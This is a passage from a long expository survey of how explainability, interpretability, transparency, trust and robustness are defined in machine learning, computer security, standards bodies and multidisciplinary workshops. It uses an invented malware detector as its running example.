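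Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably for the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats giving an explanation as one way to achieve this. Rudin, by contrast, distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones. Miller also concentrates on "why" questions and leaves aside explanations of what happened, which a security analyst investigating an alert often needs first.

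### Explaining a decision and explaining a defence

Security had its own tradition of explaining how designers had protected a system. In *Explanation and Trust*, Pieters (2010) compared this tradition with the one in AI, using expert systems and electronic voting as his main examples.

People who receive advice from an expert system usually ask why, because they want a justification, meaning reasons to think the advice is good. People using a voting machine have more reason to ask how it protects their vote. The machine's results can't show them this, because an intruder could have changed the results without anyone noticing. Voters therefore need an explanation of the protective measures, which usually comes from the designers, whereas in AI the system itself usually provides the explanation.

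Pieters noticed that the follow-up questions run in opposite directions, which he calls a mirror effect:

| | Expert system | Voting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Why did you give this advice? | How do you protect my vote? |
| Typical answer | The facts that support it | The security measures |
| Follow-up question | How did you arrive at it? | Why did you choose these measures? |
| Typical answer | The steps in the reasoning | The attacks that they prevent |

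People can talk past each other by answering the wrong question. For years the Dutch government defended its voting machines by saying nothing was wrong with them. Pieters considers this sensible for the period when voters had no alternative to compare the machines with. Then a pressure group asked for evidence of how the machines protected votes. General reassurance could not provide that evidence, and the Netherlands eventually went back to paper ballots.

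Pieters based his comparison on concepts and a few cases. A machine-learning malware detector belongs partly to both sides of it, because it makes decisions, as an expert system does, but is also a protective measure. A request to "explain the detector" could therefore mean "Why did it flag this app?" or "How do we know that nobody can get around it?" The contributions of +2.0 and +1.5 explain why the detector flagged the app, but however faithful they are, they do not show that it would stop a determined attacker.

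### Readers who mean harm

None of the four communities that Preece and colleagues describe is hostile. Their paper discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong, but treats them as a weakness for developers and theorists to deal with. It does not address the possibility that an attacker might read the explanation. This is typical of machine learning, where researchers may worry that an explanation contains too much detail, but only because it could overwhelm the reader.

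Viganò and Magazzeni include attackers among the people who seek explanations, alongside designers, users, analysts and defenders. An attacker may want to know why an attempt failed, or may have to explain a plan to accomplices. They answer the question of why anyone would want security explained by saying that everyone with a stake in a system, except the attacker, wants it to be secure.

An adversary also adds to what there is to explain. Viganò and Magazzeni include the threat model, the assumptions about who might attack a system and what those people can do. A system may be secure against outsiders but not against its own staff. Viganò and Magazzeni give the example of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a fingerprint. It can establish who is logging in, but it will not stop an employee who logs in properly and then gives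 away trade secrets. An explanation that omits this limit may describe the login correctly and still mislead the listener about how safe the system is.

A clear and correct explanation can still do harm if an adversary reads it. Besides the attacks on malware detectors described above, Nadeem and colleagues cover attacks that use explanations to compromise a model's privacy. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that manipulated explanations lead people to misinterpret a model's behaviour in audits, debugging and scientific discovery.

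In security, the possibility of an attacker changes what counts as a good explanation. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, interpretability depends on what a human can understand, and that human could be an attacker. Making a detector easier for everyone to understand would count as an improvement under this definition, but a security engineer would first ask who had gained the new understanding. An analyst also needs a faithful explanation, one that closely matches the model, but a more faithful explanation may be more useful to an attacker who obtains it.

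Standards bodies have tried to allow for this difference. ISO/IEC defines a stakeholder broadly enough to include anyone who can affect a decision or activity, which on a literal reading covers attackers. Its definition of transparency is narrower, requiring only that "appropriate" information reach "relevant" stakeholders, and a note adds that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. Whoever applies the definition must decide which information is appropriate and which stakeholders are relevant.

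ETSI says that how transparent a system should be depends on context. If the EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk and requires an assessment before it goes on the market, ETSI considers it reasonable for the system to be fully open, "at least to the assessors". The same system could then be open to an assessor and closed to the public. The layered explanation that Preece and colleagues proposed could be adapted to give each recipient only certain layers, but they intended the layers to meet different needs and did not discuss withholding any.

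Pieters describes a long dispute among security researchers about secrecy. Some think that publishing a system's protections helps attackers, while others think that public scrutiny improves the protections, and they call secrecy "security by obscurity". Both sides take hostile readers into account but disagree about whether openness helps those readers more than it helps defenders.

### Shared words that mislead

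Some words cause confusion because both fields use them so often that few people think to define them. The sentences below are about the invented detector. The readings given are typical of each field but not universal, and many researchers know both.

| Sentence | What a machine-learning researcher may understand | What a security engineer may understand |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector is a black box." | Nobody can follow how it reaches a score | Outsiders can see only its results |
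| "The detector is transparent to the phone's owner." | The owner can find out how it works | The owner does not notice that it is running |
| "The report includes an attribution." | It states how much each feature contributed to the score | It names whoever was behind the attack |
| "The company trusts the detector." | The staff believe its results | Other systems act on its results without checking them |
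| "The detector is robust." | It still works on apps unlike those in its training data | It withstands people who are trying to get past it |

ISO/IEC's draft gives "black box" as an alternative name for two different terms. A closed box is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one that does not offer intrinsic interpretability. The first term concerns access and the second concerns understanding, so a model can be either, both or neither. If a company keeps the invented detector on its own server, the detector is a closed box, although anyone who saw the formula could follow it. A large neural network that anyone can download is an opaque box but not a closed one. ISO/IEC notes that being able to see millions of parameters does not usually make them intelligible. A company that responds to a complaint about its "black box" by releasing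 the weights may therefore give people access to a model they still can't understand.

Pieters adds a sense of "black box" from the philosopher Bruno Latour, who uses the term for any arrangement whose supporting parts have become invisible, usually because it has worked for so long. It can include people and procedures as well as machines. Pieters says one could therefore call paper voting a "blacker box" than electronic voting, since paper voting's long history has hidden both its risks and its safeguards.

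The two meanings of "transparent" are nearly opposite. ETSI acknowledges that in computer science the word can describe a process that works "without the user being aware of its presence", but for AI, ETSI uses it to mean openness to examination. A phone company that promised its customers "transparent malware scanning" could keep its promise in the older sense by running the scanner without their noticing.

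Even definitions that associate transparency with openness differ in how much they require. For Rosenfeld and Richardson, an explanation is transparent only if the user can easily understand it and it matches how the system actually made the decision. ISO/IEC's requirement to communicate appropriate information is easier to meet. A company could satisfy it by describing its detector's purpose, data and limitations to customers, though this wouldn't enable them to work out why the detector had flagged a particular app.

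**Attribution.** Preece and colleagues use "attribution" for techniques that show which parts of an input most affected a network's output, often as a saliency map. Miller uses it as social scientists do, for identifying the causes of an event. He insists that this is only part of explaining, because a lay person may be unable to interpret a chain of causes. In security, attribution usually means establishing who carried out an attack. ETSI lists it with identity, attestation and non-repudiation as an element of security assurance, which suggests a similar concern with who is responsible for something.

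A single investigation can involve more than one kind of attribution. Feature attribution might show that a server's address raised an app's score more than any other feature. An investigator could then try to find out who controls that server, which would be a step towards attribution in the security sense. The score cannot identify anyone, but a manager who reads "attribution complete" in a report might easily assume that it has identified someone.

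In research on explainable AI, trust is usually something a person feels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it an attitude of users and distinguishes it from trustworthiness, a property of the system. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, which is why DARPA's programme aimed for users to trust AI "appropriately".

ETSI describes trust as a decision that one entity should trust another in a particular context. The entities can be programs as well as people, so this kind of trust doesn't require a feeling. An entity may let a third entity make the decision, or may trust another because a third entity already does. ETSI recommends assuming a zero-trust model, in which nothing is trustworthy by default and the system keeps checking every user, device and application. An explanation that reassured an analyst would not affect these checks.

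Pieters makes a different distinction. He calls reliance trust only when people have weighed the risks and alternatives first, and confidence when they haven't. By that standard, an explanation that merely makes users comfortable with a detector produces confidence. To trust the detector, they would need to know something about how it works and what could go wrong.

**Robustness** depends on what one expects to go wrong. Preece and colleagues say that developers want explanations partly to make their applications more robust, and they treat this as a matter of quality. One of their concerns is "unknown unknowns", situations nobody foresaw when the system was built. But they also cover adversarial examples, for which they found defences but no general proof of safety. Machine-learning researchers therefore study hostile inputs too, and the fields differ mostly in emphasis.

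The difference still matters when someone reports a test result. Suppose the detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious apps it has never seen before. If next month's malware resembles this sample, the detector should again catch about 95%. But an attacker has no reason to supply a representative sample, and may look for the kind of app the detector misses and produce only that kind. The 95% would be a fair measure of robustness against ordinary variation, but could be almost useless as a measure of robustness against that attacker.

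## Which common definitions have researchers proposed, and can one serve every field?

Researchers have proposed several common definitions to end this confusion. None is generally accepted, partly because people in the same line of work already use "explainability" and "interpretability" differently.

### How people in one field use the words

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich contacted 94 people with experience of explaining language-processing systems. Fourteen expressed interest and one more came by referral, and the researchers interviewed all 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten interviewees worked in industry, including one at a cybersecurity company, and five worked at universities, though the paper's limitations section gives these numbers as nine and six.

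Ten of the 15 people said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any particular output. Ten also said that explainability means accounting for a model's output. However, seven said the words were interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have defined interpretability as understanding the model itself. The engineer from the cybersecurity company included knowing "how model's weights are updated". Weights change during training, so this is closer to Lipton's algorithmic transparency than to understanding a finished model.

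Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than academic researchers, though the sample included only five or six academics, so the evidence for this difference is weak. Most interviewees wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers and partly because people who build products that affect others' lives want to know they are building them properly.

The interviewees' definitions made little visible difference to their choice of tools. All 15 used methods that change a model's input and observe the effect on its output, mainly SHAP and LIME. Eleven said their methods did not meet their goals. A shared definition might make it easier to describe where those methods fell short, but it would not improve them.

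Published papers are no more consistent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed studies of recommendation systems in 2025. It found that researchers described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly separate them. CSET sorts the descriptions into four kinds, which might read like this for a shop that recommends a tent to a customer:

| Kind of description | Invented example |
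|---|---|
| Relies on another principle | The system is transparent |
| Describes the technical design | The system follows a short list of rules |
| States that the purpose is to give a rationale | The system tells customers why it recommended the tent |
| Names an intended outcome | Customers trust the recommendations more |

An engineer could check the second claim by reading the program, but the fourth requires a study of customers. CSET found that papers tested whether a system matched the researchers' specifications far more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. It cautions that other research areas may differ.

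*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) drew on over 18,000 papers and found that only 0.7% tested their explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues had found user studies in about one paper in five. They looked at papers that introduced a method at one of twelve leading computer science conferences, while the larger survey searched a general publication database and filtered the results for claims about human explainability. Anyone who counts papers on explainability needs a definition to decide which ones qualify.

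### Treating the words as synonyms

Nauta and colleagues treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms because they did not want to exclude work that used different terminology. They gathered 606 papers from 2014 to 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method.

They define only "explanation", as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. Reasoning is how the model reached a particular decision, functioning is its internal workings, and behaviour is how it operates overall, which an observer can learn from inputs and outputs alone. For the invented malware detector, explanations would include the sum that produced 2.5, the formula, and the statement that the detector flags every unsigned app that sends text messages.

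The definition does not require an explanation to be correct. Nauta and colleagues treat correctness as one of twelve properties for judging an explanation, along with others such as completeness and compactness. An explanation that misrepresents the model therefore still meets the definition, though it is a bad one. This suits a survey because papers do not have to be removed when someone finds a fault in a method.

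Treating "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms works badly for someone choosing between a readable model and an explained one. Suppose a phone company asks for an "interpretable" malware detector. One supplier offers the three-feature formula, and another offers a neural network with SHAP values. Rudin would say that only the first supplier has met the request. If the words are synonyms, both suppliers have met it, and the company can't use either word to specify which kind of detector it wants. It could still express the difference in Nauta and colleagues' notation.

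### Separating the words

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, warned against using the words interchangeably. They collected dictionary entries and quotations from research papers for "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability", and arranged the four terms in a Venn diagram. A transparent system can be intelligible through explanations, interpretations or both. Explainability and interpretability overlap, but neither contains the other. They hold that interpreting a model is fundamentally different from explaining why a system behaves as it does. An analyst who reads the invented detector's formula is interpreting it, even if nobody writes an explanation for the phone's owner.

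Their evidence separates the two words less clearly than the diagram does. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "to explain" as one meaning of "interpret". Most of the quotations in their table on explainability are about interpretability, and in one, Miller says he equates the two.

The diagram shows the facets of a transparent system, and Clinciu and Hastie state that it excludes post hoc interpretation. It therefore leaves out opaque models with post hoc explanations, such as a neural malware detector with SHAP values, and most explanation techniques for large language models. Yet in their text they list Shapley values among the techniques for interpreting a model.

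In *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022) define interpretability as looking at the model so that a stakeholder understands how its inputs affect its outputs, and explainability as looking inside the model so that a stakeholder understands how it produced an output. Most of the Munich interviewees instead associated the model's internals with interpretability.

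Habiba and colleagues present their distinction as a synthesis of earlier definitions, but it reverses some of them. In their table of the literature, they list Lipton's question "how does the model work?" as a description of interpretability and quote another paper's statement that interpretability describes a system's internals.

The reversal would matter in a contract. If a customer demanded interpretability in Habiba and colleagues' sense, the supplier could provide a closed box that the customer may test with different apps. In the interviewees' sense, the supplier would have to let the customer see the weights. Two people who treat the words as synonyms would at least know to ask which sense was meant.

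### Defining by audience and need

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, surveyed the challenges described in 58 papers, most of them surveys themselves. Twenty-three of the papers asked for more formalism, which includes agreed definitions. To show how little agreement there was, Saeed and Omlin quote three attempts to separate the two words:

- The first calls interpretability a property of an explanation, and uses explainability for everything people do to explain.
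- Another defines interpretability as an ability to explain, and associates explainability with an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both accurate and comprehensible.
- The last says that interpretation turns abstract concepts into insights useful in a field, whereas an explanation tells users how a model reached a decision.

They propose that explainability "provides insights to a targeted audience to fulfill a need". Interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about its field. Under this definition, writers must say who receives the explanation and what for. For the invented detector, a list of contributions could help an analyst decide whether to block an app. That list might be highly interpretable to the analyst but barely so to the phone's owner.

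*Explainability won't save AI*, published by the American think tank Brookings, gives a similar example from credit scoring. A developer may want a complex dashboard for testing hypothetical cases, while an applicant may only need to know that a late payment lowered the score. The paper adds that meeting one field's goals will often not satisfy another. Saeed and Omlin's definition allows for this because its wording stays the same while the audience and the need change.

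It has more trouble with an explanation that contradicts what the audience knows. The pneumonia model described earlier had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors understood this at once and knew it could not be right, which is how the fault was discovered. Saeed and Omlin ask both whether the audience can reason with an explanation and whether it is consistent with what they know. The asthma explanation meets only the first criterion. If consistency counts towards interpretability, explanations that expose a model's mistakes will tend to score badly.

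The reverse case, an explanation that gives an invented but medically sensible reason, is worse. Such an explanation would make sense to doctors and might satisfy their need to justify a decision, but it would misrepresent the model. The definition does not mention faithfulness to the model. Saeed and Omlin call their distinction "not ideal" and describe it as an initial step.

### A definition for eight disciplines

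Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, 2022) wanted a terminology that lawyers, sociologists and engineers could share. AI4Media, an EU-funded research project, supported a public online meeting on 29 April 2021, to which the organisers invited 18 experts from institutions in eight countries. They chose the experts by publication record, interest and availability, and made sure at least one in each discipline came from outside the project. The meeting had seven short talks and a panel of five experts who took audience questions.

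The resulting paper covers law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI, sociology, labour rights and healthcare research, but not computer security. Graziani and colleagues developed the definitions from the discussion, the existing literature and the origins of the words.

Their main definition borrows an idea from mathematical logic. Logicians call one theory interpretable in another if they can translate the first into the second so that every theorem remains valid. For example, a mathematician can translate plane geometry into algebra by replacing each point with a pair of numbers and each line with an equation. Every theorem about lines then becomes a true statement about equations. By analogy, an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into language that humans understand "without affecting the validity of the system".

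Logicians know exactly what a translation must preserve, but the definition does not specify what makes an AI system valid, which weakens the analogy. Validity could mean that the translation describes the system accurately, or that the system works as well as it did before. Graziani and colleagues also relax the definition in some cases to admit approximations that preserve validity as far as possible, but they don't say how much loss is too much. It is therefore unclear whether a surrogate that matches the original model in 90% of cases would qualify. In discussing ethics, they also argue that interpretation inevitably sacrifices some meaning, either by oversimplifying or by overwhelming the reader. If so, no interpretation could meet the strict version of the definition.

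A translation that loses nothing may also be useless. Someone could describe every multiplication in a neural network in accurate, readable English sentences, but there would be millions of them, and nobody who read them would understand the network. Whether the network is then interpretable depends on whether "human-understandable" applies to each sentence or to the whole description.

The global definition also does not replace the meanings used in particular disciplines. The paper's taxonomy lists some of them underneath it:

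| Field | Meaning of AI interpretability |
|---|---|
| All fields | People can translate the system's workings and outcomes without affecting its validity |
| EU law | Someone supplies meaningful information about the system's logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Symbolic AI | It includes explanations of the system in symbolic language |
| Sociology | It must define a relationship of trust between the person and the machine |

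These definitions set different requirements. If the invented detector's owner published the formula, the detector would meet the global definition, but it would fail the sociological one if phone users still distrusted it. Graziani and colleagues use a car to illustrate a similar difference in the meaning of "transparent". Engineers think of the pistons and how they drive the engine, while lawmakers think of what the driver learns about starting, steering and stopping. The researchers say they aim to make people aware of the different meanings and give them a common reference, not to impose one taxonomy above others. This is a more modest aim than a definition that serves every field, and the table achieves it.

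Even sorting researchers' definitions has proved difficult. Graziani and colleagues list Clinciu and Hastie among those who equate "interpretable" and "explainable", although the pair had warned against doing so. In their introduction, Graziani and colleagues also cite Lipton as an author who uses the words interchangeably, but in a later section they list him among those who distinguish them.

### Taking definitions apart

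*Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a 2026 preprint, systematically reviews published definitions. It breaks each definition into semantic units, or small pieces of meaning, and reorganises the recurring ones around four entities: the AI system, the human user, their interaction and the context.

The idea is easier to follow with some definitions already discussed. The sorting below is only an illustration and does not come from the preprint:

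| Definition | AI system | Human user | Interaction | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim on interpretability | not mentioned | a human | explaining or presenting in understandable terms | not mentioned |
| Rudin on interpretability | a model of constrained form | someone who finds it useful | not mentioned | knowledge of the field |
| Saeed and Omlin on explainability | not mentioned | a targeted audience | providing insights | a need |
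| Most interviewees on interpretability | the model's internals | implied | not mentioned | not mentioned |

This arrangement makes some disagreements easier to locate. Rudin's definition includes the form of the model and Doshi-Velez and Kim's does not, so a neural network with an explanation can satisfy theirs but not hers. The preprint also compares how formal, measurable and specific the definitions are, and how much they depend on particular users, domains and contexts. It concludes that "explainability" and "interpretability" cannot be cleanly separated in the literature and are better understood as overlapping regions of one conceptual space.

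That conclusion describes usage well but is little help to someone who has to choose a definition. Two definitions can contain the same entities but relate them differently. "The user understands a true account of the model" and "the user believes an account of the model" both involve a system, a user and an interaction, but only the first requires the account to be faithful to the model. ETSI's explicability is also hard to place because it concerns the evidence a service keeps about an action. That evidence could belong to the system or to the context, and it can exist before any user asks for it.

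Published definitions are also a biased source, because users write few of them. An idea that recurs in them may only reflect what researchers habitually write about, and a phone owner's main concern could be missing from all of them.

### Sorting methods is a different task

A definition determines what counts as an explanation, while a taxonomy of methods sorts the techniques for producing one. The two are easy to confuse because papers often present them together and use words such as "local" and "post hoc" in both.

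In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith found several competing ways of building taxonomies. Some group methods by how they work, some by the kind of result they produce, and others by broader properties, such as whether an explanation is local or global. Speith argued that any one of these approaches may not be enough on its own. He discussed three remedies: a taxonomy that combines the existing ones, a database of methods, and a decision tree to help people choose a method.

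LIME shows why the approaches give different results. The Munich interview study classifies it as a perturbation-based method because it works by changing the input. Graziani and colleagues place it with feature attribution in one table and with local surrogates in another. Both labels are correct, since "feature attribution" describes the list of weights that the user receives and "local surrogate" describes the weighted sum that LIME fits to obtain them.

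People can therefore agree on how to classify LIME and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Rudin would object that LIME's simple model is not the original model. Nauta and colleagues would count LIME's output as an explanation, then ask how correct it is. Two researchers who share a definition of explanation could also classify LIME differently.

Graziani and colleagues tried to connect the two tasks with a table that marks which families of methods provide interpretability, transparency, robustness and other properties. The marks do not fit the definitions well. In the text, they recommend local methods for interpretability because these let users interpret single outcomes, but in the table they mark none of the local families as providing it. They also mark saliency maps as providing transparency, although their definition requires that a person be able to simulate the network,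 and seeing which parts of an image mattered does not make that possible.

The table also describes readable models as robust, which the paper defines as including resistance to adversarial attacks. The invented detector is readable, yet a malware author with a stolen signature could get the unsigned app past it. A security team that relied on the table would wrongly conclude that the detector resists such attacks. The accompanying text, however, states that understanding a model's behaviour is not enough to make it robust.

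### Is a general definition worth having?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" and related words lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as a small number of features, captures it. She added that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If that purpose can be achieved another way, describing the problem as a lack of interpretability confuses the problem with one possible solution. She recommended discussing the purpose directly where possible. Lipton had already asked authors to say what they meant by the word, but Krishnan doubted that they needed the word as often as they thought.

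Graziani and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who observed that people affected by a decision often wish it had not happened and do not want an explanation. A developer whose harmless app a malware detector has flagged may be in that position. A quick appeal would be more use to her than a list of feature contributions.

Even where the law does require an explanation, the general word conceals several demands. Graziani and colleagues cite work by Adrien Bibal and others, who found that the legal requirements for decisions by private organisations correspond to four levels of explanation. For the invented detector, they could be met as follows:

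| What the explanation must provide | Possible answer for the unsigned app |
|---|---|
| The main features used | It sends text messages and contacts an unknown server |
| All the features used | Those two, and whether a known publisher signed it |
| How the features combine | The detector adds a fixed amount for each feature present |
| An understandable representation of the whole model | The complete formula |

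A company that promised only an "explainable" detector could give the first answer to a customer who expected the fourth.

The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* similarly argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task that the method helps people perform better. They should also provide a model of how people are expected to use the explanation, so that others can work out whether it could improve performance at all. For an analyst sorting alerts, the task might be to separate false alarms from attacks. If the explanation adds no relevant information to the detector's score, an analyst who used the score perfectly would gain nothing from the explanation.

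Krishnan's argument works best when people know what they are looking for. Suppose a company suspects that its detector treats small software developers unfairly. It can collect harmless apps from small and large developers and compare how often the detector flags each group. The company can do this without interpreting the model or seeing inside it.

Krishnan's argument works less well when nobody has thought of the fault. The researchers who trained a traffic detector on CTU-13 had no test for whether it relied on a connection's start time, and found the problem by examining which features mattered. A trial on another network would probably have revealed that something was wrong, but not what. Krishnan could reply that people should name "finding unforeseen faults" as their aim. That would be clearer than "interpretability", but they would still need some way to examine how the model reaches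 its results. Her argument shows that people often invoke interpretability when they could do without it, but not that they always could.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defended a general concept of explanation in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They think researchers have needlessly invented special notions of explanation for neural networks, and show how four established accounts from the philosophy of science apply to networks as they do to any other phenomenon. On this view, a neural network is explainable however complex it is, even if the explanation is too complicated for anyone to understand.

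Interpretation is then something people do to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations as total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure of the original explanation. For the unsigned app, the full sum is an explanation, and the sentence "The app would have passed if a known publisher had signed it" could count as a partial, local interpretation. A surrogate for a neural network is an approximative interpretation.

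This account handles several of the difficulties above. It resembles Graziani and colleagues' idea of translation, but it names exact and approximate translations separately, so it can include surrogates without loosening the definition. A plain-English list of every multiplication in a network would be an explanation but a failed interpretation, because it is no easier to understand than the network itself. The account's terms also apply to the dispute over Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, since a surrogate is approximative while a true counterfactual is only partial.

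The drawback of the general concept is that it counts every network as explainable, so every detector would already meet a law or contract that required an explainable one. To have any effect, the law or contract would have to require an interpretation that a particular person can understand, and how much that person must understand depends on what they have to do. Anyone who uses the general concept to set a requirement therefore still has to answer Krishnan's question about aims.

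The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* also argues that researchers should start by explicitly defining an explanation, and then set out the properties that explanations must have. It attributes the unreliability and limited practical impact of explanation methods to weak foundations. This position is compatible with asking researchers to name a task. A definition can establish that a list of weights from LIME is a local, approximate account of a model, but whether the approximation is close enough depends on the task. An error that does not matter to an analyst sorting hundreds of alerts could matter a great deal to a court.

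One general concept can therefore describe explanations in every field, but it is not enough to judge whether an explanation is adequate in any of them. Security also requires considering who should not see an explanation, because an accurate one can help an attacker. All the proposals above omit this requirement. Saeed and Omlin's definition comes closest, since it lets the writer choose an audience, but it does not specify whom to exclude.

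Habiba and colleagues propose a way to work without a universal definition. In each project, a requirements engineer, whose job is to find out what people need from a system, acts as a mediator. The engineer identifies the stakeholders, asks what explanations they need and why, and establishes a common vocabulary with them. The participants then negotiate any conflicting requirements and sort the results by stakeholder. For the detector, they might agree that "explanation" means the two largest contributions for analysts and one plain sentence for phone owners. The proposal was still a work in progress in 2022, and the paper reports no trial of it.

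A project's definitions apply only within that project. If one company uses "explanation" to mean a log entry and another uses it to mean something else, both can truthfully report that their detectors explain every alert, but a regulator could not use those reports to compare the detectors. CSET warns that rules for safe AI may not be effective if researchers understand and measure explainability differently. A regulator needs at least a few terms that every company must use in the same sense.

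## What happens when workshops try to agree on definitions?

Some organisers have looked for common terms by bringing people from different professions together to talk, instead of comparing their publications. In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe one such attempt, a closed, day-long workshop they ran with the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is a research organisation whose partners include technology companies, civil society groups and universities.

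### Mixed groups and three definitions

The workshop had 33 participants from five countries: 15 people who worked on machine-learning development, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Fifteen came from companies, 12 from non-profit organisations and six from universities. None of the four categories consists of people affected by a model's decisions, though some non-profit staff may have spoken for them.

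Seven trained facilitators led the discussions. The participants first sat in groups of five or six, each with a mix of expertise, compared what "explainability" meant in their disciplines and tried to agree on a definition. Bhatt and colleagues print three of the results. They report that all the definitions included four notions: context, stakeholders, interaction (by which they mean the goal that the explanation serves) and summary. The printed examples fit this description only partly:

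| Definition, in short | Context | Stakeholders | Goal | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summarised sense of how a model works, so that stakeholders can verify that it meets its purpose | not stated | stakeholders | verification | yes |
| Brings a particular stakeholder's mental model closer to the model's behaviour | a specific context | a particular stakeholder | a chosen goal | not stated |
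| Lets people and models together make better decisions than either could alone | not stated | humans | better decisions | not stated |

Only the people and the goal appear in all three printed definitions. The groups may have mentioned the missing notions in discussion without writing them down.

The definitions also differ on what a person should learn. The first requires some knowledge of how the model works, and the second requires an accurate idea of how it behaves. The third requires only better decisions, so it would include the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, whose random highlights help users without revealing anything about the model's reasoning.

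Bhatt and colleagues combine the results into a loose definition, in which explainability refers to tools that enable a stakeholder to understand the reasoning behind a model's outcomes and, when necessary, contest it. None of the three printed definitions mentions contesting anything, but the idea came up in the second half of the day, when participants regrouped to discuss finance, healthcare, media and social services. One participant, from a civil society organisation, described officials who check whether farmers comply with government rules. These officials grow sceptical of a model if they cannot override its prediction about a particular farmer.

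Several disagreements remained. One policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's internals without a clear objective. An academic suggested replacing "explainability" with "intelligibility", which would cover everything people can know or infer about a model. This would name the whole subject, but people would still have to separate explainability from interpretability. A British parliamentary committee had already adopted "intelligibility" for the whole subject, while Clinciu and Hastie had put it in their diagram as one of four separate terms.

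Another participant doubted that post hoc methods should be called explanations, because nobody can be sure that their results match what happens inside the model. Bhatt and colleagues still call them explanations and recommend teaching people about the methods' limits.

In the discussion of rental applications, participants thought a system should tell rejected applicants how to improve their chances, and they favoured counterfactual explanations for people without expertise. They also worried that applicants might use explanations to "game" the system, a problem that matters more in security. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that if an explanation encourages the average user to do this, the model may be relying on unfair or unimportant attributes. Rudin gives a similar reply to those who defend secret scores. This argument works for tenants, most of whom want to qualify honestly, but a malware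 author will look for a way round even a well-designed detector. The definition assumes that the system's owner wants to help the stakeholder who gains understanding.

### An open meeting about uses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft report on four principles of explainable AI and invited comments. The comments led to an online workshop on 26–28 January 2021. It had 920 registrations and 563 attendees, far more than the Partnership on AI's closed workshop.

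The programme began with an overview of the draft, followed by three panels on the role of explanations during an AI system's life cycle, their place in trustworthy AI, and risk management. Five of the nine panellists worked for large companies: Hitachi, IBM, Google, Bank of America and Microsoft. Over the next two days, participants met in 42 breakout rooms for an hour each, and each room discussed one of the same three topics. No session was asked to define "explainability" or "interpretability", and the workshop produced no definition of either term.

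The summary consists of themes. Panellists stressed the need to know who is explaining what to whom, which is nearly the same question that policymakers and engineers had arrived at in the Partnership on AI's workshop. Participants agreed that people need some form of explanation throughout a system's life, but discussed at length where its beginning, middle and end lie. In the sessions on risk, they stressed the importance of common terms and "a common taxonomy", which the Partnership on AI's groups had tried to write.

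Participants in the same sessions also discussed the risks of explainable AI, which most published definitions omit. They said that it carries risks to privacy and security, and that explaining the wrong amount to the wrong audience is itself a risk. They also said that explanations can help by making decisions easier to trace.

NIST states that the summary records outside perspectives, not its own official position. The summary attributes most remarks to "participants" without saying how many agreed, so a view could have come from everyone present or from one person. NIST planned to revise its draft using both the workshop and the written comments, so the summary alone does not show which of them prompted a given change.

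About five weeks later, on 3–4 March, the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, held another workshop sponsored by NIST. According to the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), NIST's aims included a common vocabulary for several disciplines. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research explained that interpretability is difficult to define and measure because stakeholders need different things from it. She suggested testing which features of a model help users achieve their goals. The planning committee's four closing themes covered measurement, oversight, feedback and designing for failure, but did not include a shared vocabulary.

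### Editing a standard in an afternoon

The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative led by the Alan Turing Institute, held a five-hour workshop at the institute in London on 11 January 2023. It asked participants to work on the wording of two early drafts from ISO and IEC, one on transparency (ISO/IEC 12792) and one on explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were helping to develop the standards, guided the discussion. The participants came from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities.

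They started from existing draft definitions and proposed amendments. The result, in AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, defines interpretability once and explainability twice. Each of the three definitions has a label in angle brackets, a device that ISO uses to mark the subject field in which a definition applies:

| Term | Label | Requirement, in short |
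|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | algorithms | A stakeholder can easily and promptly comprehend the system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working as intended and expected, and how different inputs could change the outcome |
| Explainability | algorithms | The system can correctly and promptly produce the reasons for its own behaviour, so that people can examine whether it is working as intended and how different inputs could change the outcome |
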